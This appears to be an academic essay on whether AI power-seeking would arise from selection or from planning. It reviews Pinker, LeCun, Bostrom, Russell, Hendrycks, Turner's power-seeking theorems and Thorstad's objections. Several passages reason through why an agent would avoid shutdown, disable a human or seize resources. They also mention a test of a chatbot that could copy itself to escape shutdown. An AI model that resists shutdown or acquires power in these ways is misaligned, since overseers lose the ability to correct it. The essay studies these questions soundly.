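# Selection and planning as sources of acquisitiveness in humans and AI systems

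## The objection that power drives come from evolution

Acquisitiveness is a tendency to gather resources, control or influence beyond what the present task needs. It is common in humans, many of whom go on accumulating money, land and rank long after they have enough to live on. Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would behave the same way is an old question. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, trace it to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek resources and power largely regardless of the purpose their makers give them. Others think this expectation projects human nature onto machines. They argue that people want power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems don't share.

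The disagreement is largely about where acquisitiveness comes from. When things that copy themselves compete, selection can favor those disposed to gather resources. A single agent with no competitors can also become acquisitive through planning, by working out that resources would help it achieve its goals. The evolutionary objection accounts for selection but tends to leave out planning.

### The argument of Pinker, Zador and LeCun

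The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argued that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributes history's despots to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. *We’re told to fear robots*, a 2018 book extract in Popular Science, gives a fuller version of the argument. Pinker writes there that natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. He argues that a system designed by people could lack those goals, and might just as easily think like the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, who use their ingenuity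 to barbecue themselves for human diners.

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun attribute the drive for domination to evolution. They argue that intelligence does not generate this drive "any more than horns do", and that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection". They cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

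The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Intelligence is a means of attaining goals and supplies no goal of its own.
2. Humans want to dominate and to amass resources because natural selection left them with those wants.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.
4. Apart from natural selection, only a deliberate choice by its designers would make an AI system seek power.
5. Therefore, AI systems will not seek power unless someone builds them to.

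Neither Pinker nor Zador and LeCun state premise 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Premises 1 to 3 support only the weaker claim that AI systems *need not* want power. Much of what the three wrote stays within that claim, such as Pinker's denial that any law forces intelligent agents to become conquerors. But Zador and LeCun also ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and they answer flatly that it would not. The elephants and orangutans are decent evidence for premise 1, that intelligence can exist without a taste for dominance, but they do not rule out that an agent might come to seek resources by some other route.

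Both sides accept premise 1. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks superintelligent machines could be very dangerous, defends it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent wants for its own sake. Like Pinker, he is wary of anthropomorphism. He writes that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, reputation or offspring, and that its one fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The replies to the objection therefore dispute premises 3 and 4 instead.

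### Two replies

Several authors dispute premise 4, arguing that planning is enough to make a system seek power. An AI system that inherited no wants may still predict the results of its actions, and if it does so well, it will find that money, computing power and its own continued operation are useful for almost anything. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun and Zador in a public exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy decision problem in which a machine's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the human. The optimal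 solution includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the machine needs "no built-in survival instinct" for this, only the aim of fetching the coffee.

The other reply denies premise 3. Natural selection does not require flesh or DNA, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it already acts on AI. Competing companies and militaries adopt and copy the systems that serve them best, and over many rounds the surviving systems will tend to be selfish and power-seeking even if nobody designed them that way. Hendrycks thus accepts most of what Pinker believes about human beings. If competition made people want to dominate, that is a reason to worry about AI systems that are also shaped by competition.

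### The squirrel and the shopper

A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn and a shopper who buys water, tinned food and batteries after hearing that a storm is coming both have more than they need today. An observer who counted only what they had stored would see the same behaviour in both.

Tree squirrels hoard food for times when it is scarce, as Chow explains in *Flying squirrels, hidden treasures* (2023). American red squirrels mostly keep their store in one place, while Eastern grey squirrels tend to hide items one by one, in tree cavities, between logs or in holes in the ground. Hoarding can spread without any squirrel foreseeing the winter, as long as squirrels that bury food survive the lean months more often and leave more young with the same tendency. This process is selection, a change in a population because some variants persist or leave more copies than others. A variant's fitness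 is the rate at which it persists or leaves copies in a given environment. Squirrels pass the tendency to their young through genes. A gene is a replicator, meaning anything whose copies keep its traits largely intact. A prompt or the set of numerical weights that make up an AI model would also be a replicator. In squirrels, selection has produced a drive, which is a standing disposition to pursue something whether or not it serves a further goal on that occasion.

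The shopper is a planner, an agent that chooses actions by predicting how well their results serve its goal. Her final goal is to keep her household safe and fed. Buying batteries is a planned subgoal, something she pursues only because she expects it to serve a final goal. She can have this subgoal even if none of her ancestors survived by buying batteries and she has never bought them before.

Now suppose that storms come every autumn and that stocking up always proves useful. After some years she may reach for the batteries as soon as she sees the storm display, without considering the forecast or the generator she has since installed. This is a habit, a behaviour that past reward has made likely and that a situation triggers without any prediction of its results. A similar principle underlies reinforcement learning, which is training that makes behaviour more likely when a high score,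 called reward, follows it. Reinforcement learning complicates the objection because it can shape what an AI system does without generations of ancestors and, at least in principle, without planning by the system.

An evolved drive can evidently adjust to circumstances, so flexibility alone does not distinguish a squirrel's drive to store food from a shopper's planning. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* reports that fox squirrels spent about 7.1 seconds on average covering the food they had buried when other squirrels were present and 5.1 seconds when none were. They also took longer in summer (8.5 seconds) than in the fall (5.2 seconds).

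The word "drive" can be confusing in this literature. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, uses it for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes clear that he means instrumental subgoals that turn up in many different systems. These are planned subgoals, like the shopper's batteries. Bostrom complained about calling such subgoals drives, because one would not normally say that people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, although filing them helps people avoid trouble that would interfere with most other aims.

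Some people still confuse having a reason to survive with having a survival instinct. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers let a chatbot learn that it would be shut down and that it could copy itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded from the test that AI systems "want to survive like we do". When the reporter asked him whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered with the argument about subgoals. If sound, that argument gives a machine a reason to survive, but it doesn't give the machine an instinct and so doesn't make it want to survive in the way people do.

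### When acquisition starts, when it stops and what would prevent it

The distinction would matter little if drives and planned subgoals always led to the same conduct. They come apart in at least three respects.

A drive can affect an agent's behaviour before the agent understands what the drive is for. Birds that store food provide some evidence of this. The review *Development of cognition in corvids* reports that young ravens and Californian scrub-jays make the basic movements of caching, such as pushing objects into the ground, before they can retrieve a fully hidden item on their own. Effective caching appears later. A planned subgoal, by contrast, depends on understanding, since the shopper buys nothing extra until she connects the storm with an empty shelf. If planning is the source of acquisitiveness in AI, then a system that predicts poorly should show little of it, and a more capable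 one could start acquiring resources quite abruptly. Bostrom expects this, since he holds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would be useful to them. He also holds that an agent that had been cooperating would change course at once if it came to expect more from doing otherwise. If selection is the source, the trait would spread over rounds of copying, and could do so among systems that do not understand why it is useful.

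The shopper stops stocking up when the cupboard is full or the forecast clears. Her behaviour is context-sensitive, meaning that it stops or changes when it no longer serves its purpose. A squirrel living beside a feeder that never runs empty, by contrast, is still disposed to bury food. LeCun relied on context-sensitivity in his answer to Russell in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He wrote that once the robot has brought the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and its owner can turn it off. By "instinct" he too must mean a planned subgoal, since an instinct would not disappear.

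But LeCun's point holds only for goals that can be completed, and perhaps not for all of those. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. LeCun also argued that subgoals are in general much weaker than hardwired objectives, because otherwise orangutans, which are clever, would try to dominate. The orangutan example is weak evidence because orangutans live largely alone. A solitary animal may have little to gain from ruling others, and if so, even a good planner in its position wouldn't try to.

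The two mechanisms also call for different remedies. Keeping a planner from acquiring resources means changing its reasons for doing so. LeCun would write safeguard terms into the machine's objective and keep the ability to add more when unforeseen problems arise. Countering selection means changing what gets copied across the whole population. A safeguard inside one system does little if rival systems without it spread faster, and Hendrycks expects that even if some developers build altruistic AI, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. Controlling what gets copied may also be a slow way to remove an existing drive. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, observes that cattle and pigs still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. Conversely, ending all competition among AI developers would not stop a single planner with an open-ended goal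 from acquiring resources.

### Who relies on which mechanism

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell base their arguments on planning. Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against good players. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals to get them. This reasoning doesn't assume a history of competition, so the claim that AI did not evolve does not count against it.

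The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that this settles what agents will do or how far they will go. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

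Hendrycks relies on both selection and planning. In his account, planning leads AI agents to gain power because they can use it to achieve their goals. Competition then makes this behaviour common, because companies adopt those agents for their effectiveness.

Boudry takes the strongest position. He and Friederich accept that blind selection, in which no agent with foresight decides which variants to copy, would tend to make AI systems selfish and dominance-seeking. But human developers do decide, at least for now, and the two liken the result to domestication. Their joint paper sets aside the planning argument. In a later essay for Human Progress, Boudry rejects that argument too, as another projection from evolved creatures, whose goals persist across every situation, while a machine's need not. He again uses chess as a counterexample, pointing out that no chess engine resists being switched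 off when it is about to deliver mate, although it cannot checkmate anyone if it is unplugged.

Boudry's example of chess engines shows that a system can play excellent chess without planning for its own survival. An engine searches over moves on a board and cannot make predictions about its power supply. Omohundro, however, supposes a robot that can foresee the consequences of being unplugged and choose its actions accordingly. Boudry's example does not show what a system with that ability would do.

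## How selection among competitors produces acquisitive traits

Selection, which can lead squirrels to hoard without foreseeing the winter, has modest requirements. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which biologists usually call variation, heredity and differential fitness:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
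2. Offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect fitness.
3. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change over the generations. The conditions don't mention genes, and Lewontin points out that inheritance through culture would also work. He also describes selection among molecules. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA with a copying enzyme and the four building blocks of RNA. Copying errors produced mutants, and some of these took over. One copied itself faster than the original when any of the building blocks was in short supply. Another resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so resistance was an advantage only when the chemical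 was present.

Boudry and Friederich stress that these conditions are minimal and that populations can meet them to different degrees. This is part of their argument against treating AI development as ordinary natural selection. Most computer viruses, for example, make many copies of themselves but have no source of new variants.

### The arithmetic of a small advantage

Suppose a population contains two types. The satiable type stops gathering food when it has eaten enough, and the acquisitive type carries on. Thanks to the extra food, the acquisitive type grows by 3 percent a generation and the satiable type by 2 percent. Both breed true, and the acquisitive type starts at 1 percent of the population. The discrete replicator equation gives its share one generation later:

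p′ = p × w / W

Here p is the type's share now and p′ its share in the next generation. The type's fitness, w, is the number of individuals it will have in the next generation for each one it has now, which is 1.03 for the acquisitive type. W is the population's average fitness, which starts at 0.01 × 1.03 + 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0201, so the acquisitive type's share rises from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent in one generation. The equation can also use growth rates, as in *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations*. The change in share is then p × (r − R) / (1 + R), where r is the type's growth rate and R is the population's average, so a type spreads whenever it grows faster than average.

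To find out how long the takeover lasts, it is easiest to follow the ratio of acquisitive to satiable individuals. This starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each generation, a little under 1 percent. The two types are equally common when that factor, multiplied by itself t times, reaches 99:

t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 471

After about 471 generations, half the population is acquisitive, and after another 471, 99 percent is. With human generations of 25 years, the first 471 would take almost 12,000 years. During that time, the satiable type multiplies more than 11,000-fold, but its share of the population still falls from 99 percent to half. The same calculation applies outside biology, for example to two groups of investors whose fortunes grow at 3 and 2 percent a year.

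The replicator equation follows the shares of distinct types. The Price equation, which George Price derived in the early 1970s, follows the average of any trait that can be given a number:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

- z is the value of the trait in one individual, and Z is its average in the population.
- ΔZ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- w is an individual's fitness, and W is the average fitness.
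- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter.
- Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring in the trait.
- E is the average over all parents.

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the first term on the right side of the equation selection and the second transmission. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (Duthie and Luque, 2025) gives an example with three annual plants that bear 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 kilograms of fruit. The first two leave one descendant each and the third leaves two. Better soil also adds 0.1 kilograms to every plant's yield in the next generation. Average yield rises from 1.1 to 1.3 kilograms. Half of the increase comes from selection and half from the soil, which the equation counts as transmission.

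In the example of the two types, let z be 1 for an acquisitive individual and 0 for a satiable one, so that Z is the acquisitive share. When that share is 1 percent, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.000099, and the share rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point in a generation. When the share is one half, the covariance is 0.0025 and the share rises by about a quarter of a point, some 25 times as fast. Gardner explains that the covariance equals the amount by which fitness rises with the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. The advantage of being acquisitive is the same in both cases, but the share rises more slowly when 99 percent of the population is satiable because the trait then varies very little.

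The transmission term matters too. Suppose that one in a hundred of the offspring of acquisitive parents turned out satiable. At the start the term would be −0.000103, slightly larger in magnitude than the covariance, so the acquisitive type would not spread. In a later statement of the three conditions, which *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, Lewontin called them sufficient as well as necessary and said that any trait meeting them may be expected to evolve. That seems a little too strong, because here the types vary, offspring nearly always resemble their parents and the acquisitive type is fitter, yet imperfect copying more than cancels its advantage.

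Some biologists regard the Price equation as trivial because it follows from the definitions of its terms and cannot predict anything until someone supplies the fitnesses. Gardner reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly that. Both are right here. The equation defines selection for acquisitiveness as a positive covariance between gathering and fitness, but it doesn't determine whether a given population has one.

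### When gathering pays

Gathering carries risks. An animal that forages for longer meets more predators, and one that defends a large store gets into more fights. Duthie and Luque define an individual's fitness as its births minus deaths plus one, so these risks are easy to include. If gathering adds 2 percentage points to the acquisitive type's mortality, its fitness falls from 1.03 to 1.01, below the satiable type's 1.02. Starting from half of the population, it would now shrink to 1 percent in about 466 generations. The two types would be equally fit if gathering added 1 percentage point to mortality, because the additional food raises fitness by only 0.01.

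The benefit of acquiring resources also depends on the environment. Lewontin observes that selection does not need scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still favors the one that divides faster. A strain that took in more broth than it needed would gain nothing, and would lose ground if the effort slowed its division. Selection favors acquisition only where resources limit copying and gathering them helps copying more than it hinders it. Resources need not be limiting all the time. Squirrels, for example, hoard food in autumn for the winter, when it is scarce.

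Gathering usually benefits an animal only up to a point. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes a result that the biologist Eric Charnov proved about animals that feed on scattered patches of food. As an animal empties a patch, it gets less food there each minute. It does best to leave when that rate falls to the average it could achieve across the whole habitat, including time spent searching. An animal that stayed until the patch was bare would gather more from that patch but less overall. So selection for gathering often also favors stopping at the right time, and an evolved appetite without any limit would need a special explanation.

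Sometimes gathering more harms a larger unit to which the gatherer belongs. Lewontin gives the example of a mutation in a particle that copies itself inside the cells of the mould *Aspergillus*. The faulty particle suppresses the normal one and so spreads within the mould, but a mould that contains only the faulty version dies. Selection among moulds therefore counters selection among particles, and the two reach a balance.

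### Tierra, a world without planners

All of this could happen without any individual planning. That is hard to demonstrate in living populations because many animals can partly foresee the results of their actions. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a computer simulation populated by short programs that copy themselves and cannot foresee anything. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray complained that biology had in practice studied only one instance of life, the one on Earth, and he presented Tierra as a second.

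Ray wrote the first program by hand. It was 80 machine instructions long and, according to the media-art festival Ars Electronica, contained only code for self-replication. It calculated its own size and position in the computer's memory, then copied itself to another position one instruction at a time. Random changes to the memory introduced mutations. Once the memory was full, a routine called the reaper killed old or defective programs to make room for new ones. The programs therefore competed for memory to occupy and processor time to run their instructions. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats memory as the "material" resource of this world and processor time as its "energy".

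Parasites soon appeared in Tierra, where a program could run its neighbours' instructions. Some mutants had lost their own copying code but reproduced by running a neighbour's. They were shorter than their hosts, so each copy took less time and memory. Hosts that were immune to the parasites then spread. Ray had not written any instruction to exploit other programs, and no program could represent another or predict what it would do.

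Tierra is good evidence that competition can produce, without any planning, creatures that live off the resources of others, but it is weaker evidence about acquisitiveness. The parasites succeeded by needing less memory than their hosts. They stored nothing for later and used a neighbour's code only to copy themselves. Ray had also built scarcity into the system by fixing the size of the memory and adding the reaper.

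The example of the two types was simplified, because their growth rates stayed the same however common each type became. A parasite, by contrast, does well while hosts are plentiful and badly when they are rare, because it cannot copy itself without one. Taking from others can be limited in the same way in any population, since each taker gains less as more individuals live by taking and fewer are left to take from.

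### Why selection installs a want for the means

Unlike the programs in Tierra, which want nothing, animals want things, mostly food, sex, safety or rank. Yet selection rewards only leaving descendants, so one might expect it to produce creatures whose single final goal is to have descendants. They would seek food only as a planned subgoal, the way the shopper seeks batteries. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why evolution did not do this. In economists' terms, the question is why food appears at all in our utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much we want it.

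One possible reason selection would make individuals value consumption is that they have too few offspring to learn from. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies an individual that repeatedly chooses between two options without knowing what each tends to yield. Each outcome is a rate of consumption, which produces offspring at a certain rate. An individual whose utility function scores consumption by the offspring it tends to produce can quickly adapt to any pair of options using a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, Robson proves that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the options are must lead the individual to choose as if it had this utility function. An individual that ignored consumption and counted its actual children would make mistakes because it would have so few to count.

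Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, quantify the mistake. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the probabilities reversed. A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. One type of individual, the experimenter, tries each option once and then commits to whichever yielded more offspring, tossing a coin if they tied. It ends up with the worse option a third of the time. Another type is born preferring A and always chooses it. Experimenters average 14/9 offspring after committing, so individuals born preferring A have about 7 percent more offspring per generation. By the replicator equation, a born preference that started at 1 percent of a population of experimenters would reach half of it in about 67 generations.

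Despite the advantages of inherited preferences over experience, Rayo and Robson argue, selection left some choices to the individual because each source of information covers what the other misses. Ancestral experience shows that food is good for survival, and it would be wasteful for each individual to relearn this. But it cannot show where the food is this week. Individuals can find that out, and they are quite good at it. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two feeding options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food at first to learn which was better, and came within 5 percent of the best possible result. An animal that inherits a desire for food but chooses how to get it uses both kinds of information.

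Robson compares this arrangement to the chess program Deep Blue, which could not calculate most positions to the end of the game. Instead, it searched a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by the pieces left on the board and their placement. Pieces matter only because they help to win, but valuing them helps a program play better when it cannot calculate as far as the win.

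Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out how strong such a want should be. Their agent can accept or reject an option, say a meal. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Let D be the true difference that eating makes to the chance of success, and d the agent's own estimate of that difference. If success is worth 1 to the agent and the act of eating is worth y, the agent eats whenever y + d is greater than zero. The value of y that leads to the most success satisfies

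E(D | d = −y) = 0

This means the agent should be torn between eating and not eating exactly when the two are, on average, equally good. If it already judges such cases correctly, the best y is zero, and it needs no appetite beyond its wish to succeed. If it misjudges them, an appetite can correct the error. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of success after eating varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. The chance after not eating is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When the two chances look equal, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. The best y is 1/3, so the meal itself should feel a third as good as success.

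The strength of the want therefore depends on how badly the agent misjudges the thing's value in close cases. An agent needs no separate appetite for something very valuable if it understands what that thing leads to. But when an agent's impressions carry hardly any information, the agent does better if the appetite overrides them almost completely. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can keep from blinking for only a few seconds, presumably because our ancestors almost never had good reason to think they should stop.

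Famine is the example most relevant to acquisitiveness. An individual cannot learn from its own life that a famine may follow many generations of ample food. If it concludes that food is plentiful and a particular meal isn't worth the trouble, it may well be wrong, but a strong appetite will make it eat anyway. In this model, the creature keeps eating even when its best estimate is that it has enough. This behavior looks like acquisitiveness, and it arises because the creature reasons badly about rare disasters.

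The same model predicts a stronger urge when the resource is in front of the agent. Hunting conditions change from year to year in ways a hunter can observe, so a hunter who judges a trip too dangerous is probably right. His judgement that he can do without the steak already on the fire is less reliable. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection could handle both cases by making the steak moderately pleasant to eat and unpleasant to leave uneaten. The hunter would then rely more on reasoning when deciding whether to hunt and more on appetite when deciding whether to eat.

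These models show that selection could produce wants for the means of reproduction, and under what conditions it would, but they do not establish that human wants arose this way. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that taking those ideas seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Rayo and Robson offer one piece of evidence that people value the means for their own sake. Fertility fell as incomes rose in modern times, although people who cared only about descendants would presumably have spent the extra income on having more children.

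Samuelson and Swinkels also prove that an agent that perfectly understood how the world works would leave more descendants if it wanted only descendants. It would still gather food, but only as a means to that end. Rayo and Robson think people already treat money as a means. They list food, prestige and sex among the things people want as ends, but say people want money for what it will buy. People have to work out, or learn from others, that money is worth having.

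## How a single planner arrives at resource-seeking

Working out that money is worth having takes only a goal and some ability to predict, and an AI system could have both. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro set out to refute the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. Bostrom later developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, and Russell reduced the reasoning to a robot fetching coffee. All three rely on much the same steps:

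1. An agent has a final goal, which can be almost anything.
2. It predicts the results of the actions open to it and takes the one whose results serve the goal best.
3. Resources and continued operation let an agent bring about results that it otherwise could not, or make success more likely.
4. For most goals, some of these additional results are better than anything the agent could achieve without them.
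5. The agent therefore acquires resources and keeps itself running whenever this adds more to its goal than it costs.

None of the steps involves competitors, ancestors or emotions. Russell's robot faces a human who might switch it off, but the human is not a rival for the coffee. A power cable that was equally likely to fail would also give the robot a reason to protect itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recall an example with no other agent. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search.

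Step 5 holds only if the robot gains more than it loses by disabling the human. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to the robot and no coffee is worth 0, and the human has a 1 percent chance of switching it off on the way. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human first, so it disables the human. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous because they may retaliate. If retaliation would stop the robot more than 1 percent of the time, it does better to leave the human alone. A penalty of more than 0.01 for harming people would have the same effect. Russell answered that disabling the human is optimal in the problem as he had defined it. He was right about that, but Zador's point matters for predicting what a real machine would do, since real problems include risks and penalties that Russell's leaves out.

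### The hub example

A small example makes "most goals" in step 4 more precise. An agent has two moves. One leads to outcome A and ends there, and the other leads to a hub, from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so suppose the values it places on the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite. Three of the four lie beyond the hub, so the agent moves to the hub three times in four. With n outcomes beyond the hub, the probability is n/(n + 1), or about 91 percent for ten outcomes.

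If A represents being switched off and the hub represents staying in operation, three quarters of such agents will avoid being switched off, though none of them values staying in operation for its own sake.

Many would also take risks to reach the hub. Let the values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that the move to the hub carries a probability q of a disaster worth 0. The agent still chooses the hub if

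(1 − q) × (the best of B, C and D) > A

The best of three such draws averages 3/4, and the chance that A falls below any given number between 0 and 1 equals that number, so the inequality holds with probability (3/4) × (1 − q). Even if the way to the hub is fatal one time in three (q = 1/3), half of the agents will take it.

Delay has the same effect. If agents discount outcomes beyond the hub by a third because they come later, only half of them go there. For some goals, delay defeats the purpose. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would be irrational, because it would only delay the delivery.

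The example also assumes that the agent cares which of B, C and D it gets. If it always valued all three equally, having a choice among them would be worth nothing, and it would go to the hub only half the time.

### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version, which Thorstad sets out in detail. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step. They define the power of a state s as

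Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

- V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts optimally.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself, which they subtract because power concerns the future.
- E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have.
- The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

To compare options, Turner and colleagues consider every way of acting from a state and record how often each one takes the agent to each state, counting later visits for less. State s offers at least as many options as state t if the records for s include all the records for t, possibly after swapping the names of some states. They proved that s then has at least as much power as t for most reward functions. Suppose two moves lead into separate regions that the agent cannot reach in any other way, and the first region offers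 at least as many options as the second. Turner and colleagues also proved that, for most reward functions, the first move is at least as likely to be optimal as the second.

"Most" has a technical meaning here. A claim holds for most reward functions if, among all the ways to shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many make the claim true as make its reverse true. In the hub example, an agent might value the four outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Of the 24 ways to assign these values, 18 put the 4 beyond the hub. The general theorems do not establish how large the majority is.

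Turner and colleagues apply the results to an agent that can enter either of two rooms or be shut down. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it offers the fewest options, and either room is better under most reward functions. The agent acts optimally, and its rewards depend only on the states it visits. The model does not cover how an agent gets its reward function, which for an AI system would mean its training. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

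Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly, in a universe divided into regions. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region, but could gain more resources there than it would use up in taking them. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy involves taking something from that region.

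Their toy universe consists of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its home region contains four 0s, and it wants as many 1s there as possible. It does not care about a neighbouring region of four bits. Using only its home region, the agent would burn two bits to change the other two, ending up with two 1s. Burning the four neighbouring bits instead gives it enough energy to change all four home bits into 1s.

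Mild concern for the neighbouring region would not protect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent still takes resources from a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region. In this example the gain is 2, so the agent would spare the region only if it would lose at least that much by burning it. They conclude that anyone who expects a powerful AI system to leave people alone must show that the system would lose more than it gained by stripping the places where people live. They doubt that anyone can show this, because a square meter of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

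### How much the theorems predict

Thorstad uses the example of a bank he would not rob to distinguish what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will do. He also raises three objections to the theorems themselves.

Avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. In Turner's sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

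Another objection concerns how the model counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can wander through forever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either the danger is easy to avoid, because designers can offer agents a Dreamland, or sophisticated agents will see that its states are all much alike, and the number of states is a poor guide to what they will choose. In the second case, Dreamland is like the hub whose three outcomes are worth the same. The objection weakens arguments from counting states more than it weakens the argument about resources, since the things money can buy differ in ways that matter for many goals.

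Thorstad's remaining objection is the most important. An agent acts on the values it has, so shuffled versions of those values matter only if it could easily have had them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he was ever likely to have. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would multiply the shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, the figure of three in four applies to an agent whose wants are entirely unknown. An agent reliably trained to prefer A would never go to the hub, however many outcomes lay beyond it. Thorstad expects that even imperfect training would teach a superintelligent system to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. The theorems leave out training, so they can't be used to judge whether he is right.

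Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random, and finds that even then they bias its choices only slightly. In a one-off choice between two actions, neither is more likely than the other. With three or more, random desires somewhat favour actions that leave less to chance. In one example, the agent chooses the most predictable of three actions about 38 percent of the time, the next 33 percent and the least predictable 29 percent. Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, for much the same reason as in the hub example, and, in some decisions, a bias towards preserving one's own desires.

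He denies that a bias towards later choices amounts to a bias towards survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which it gets the same choice again if it survives. Most of the plans open to it begin with roulette. An agent with random desires that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will therefore usually play.

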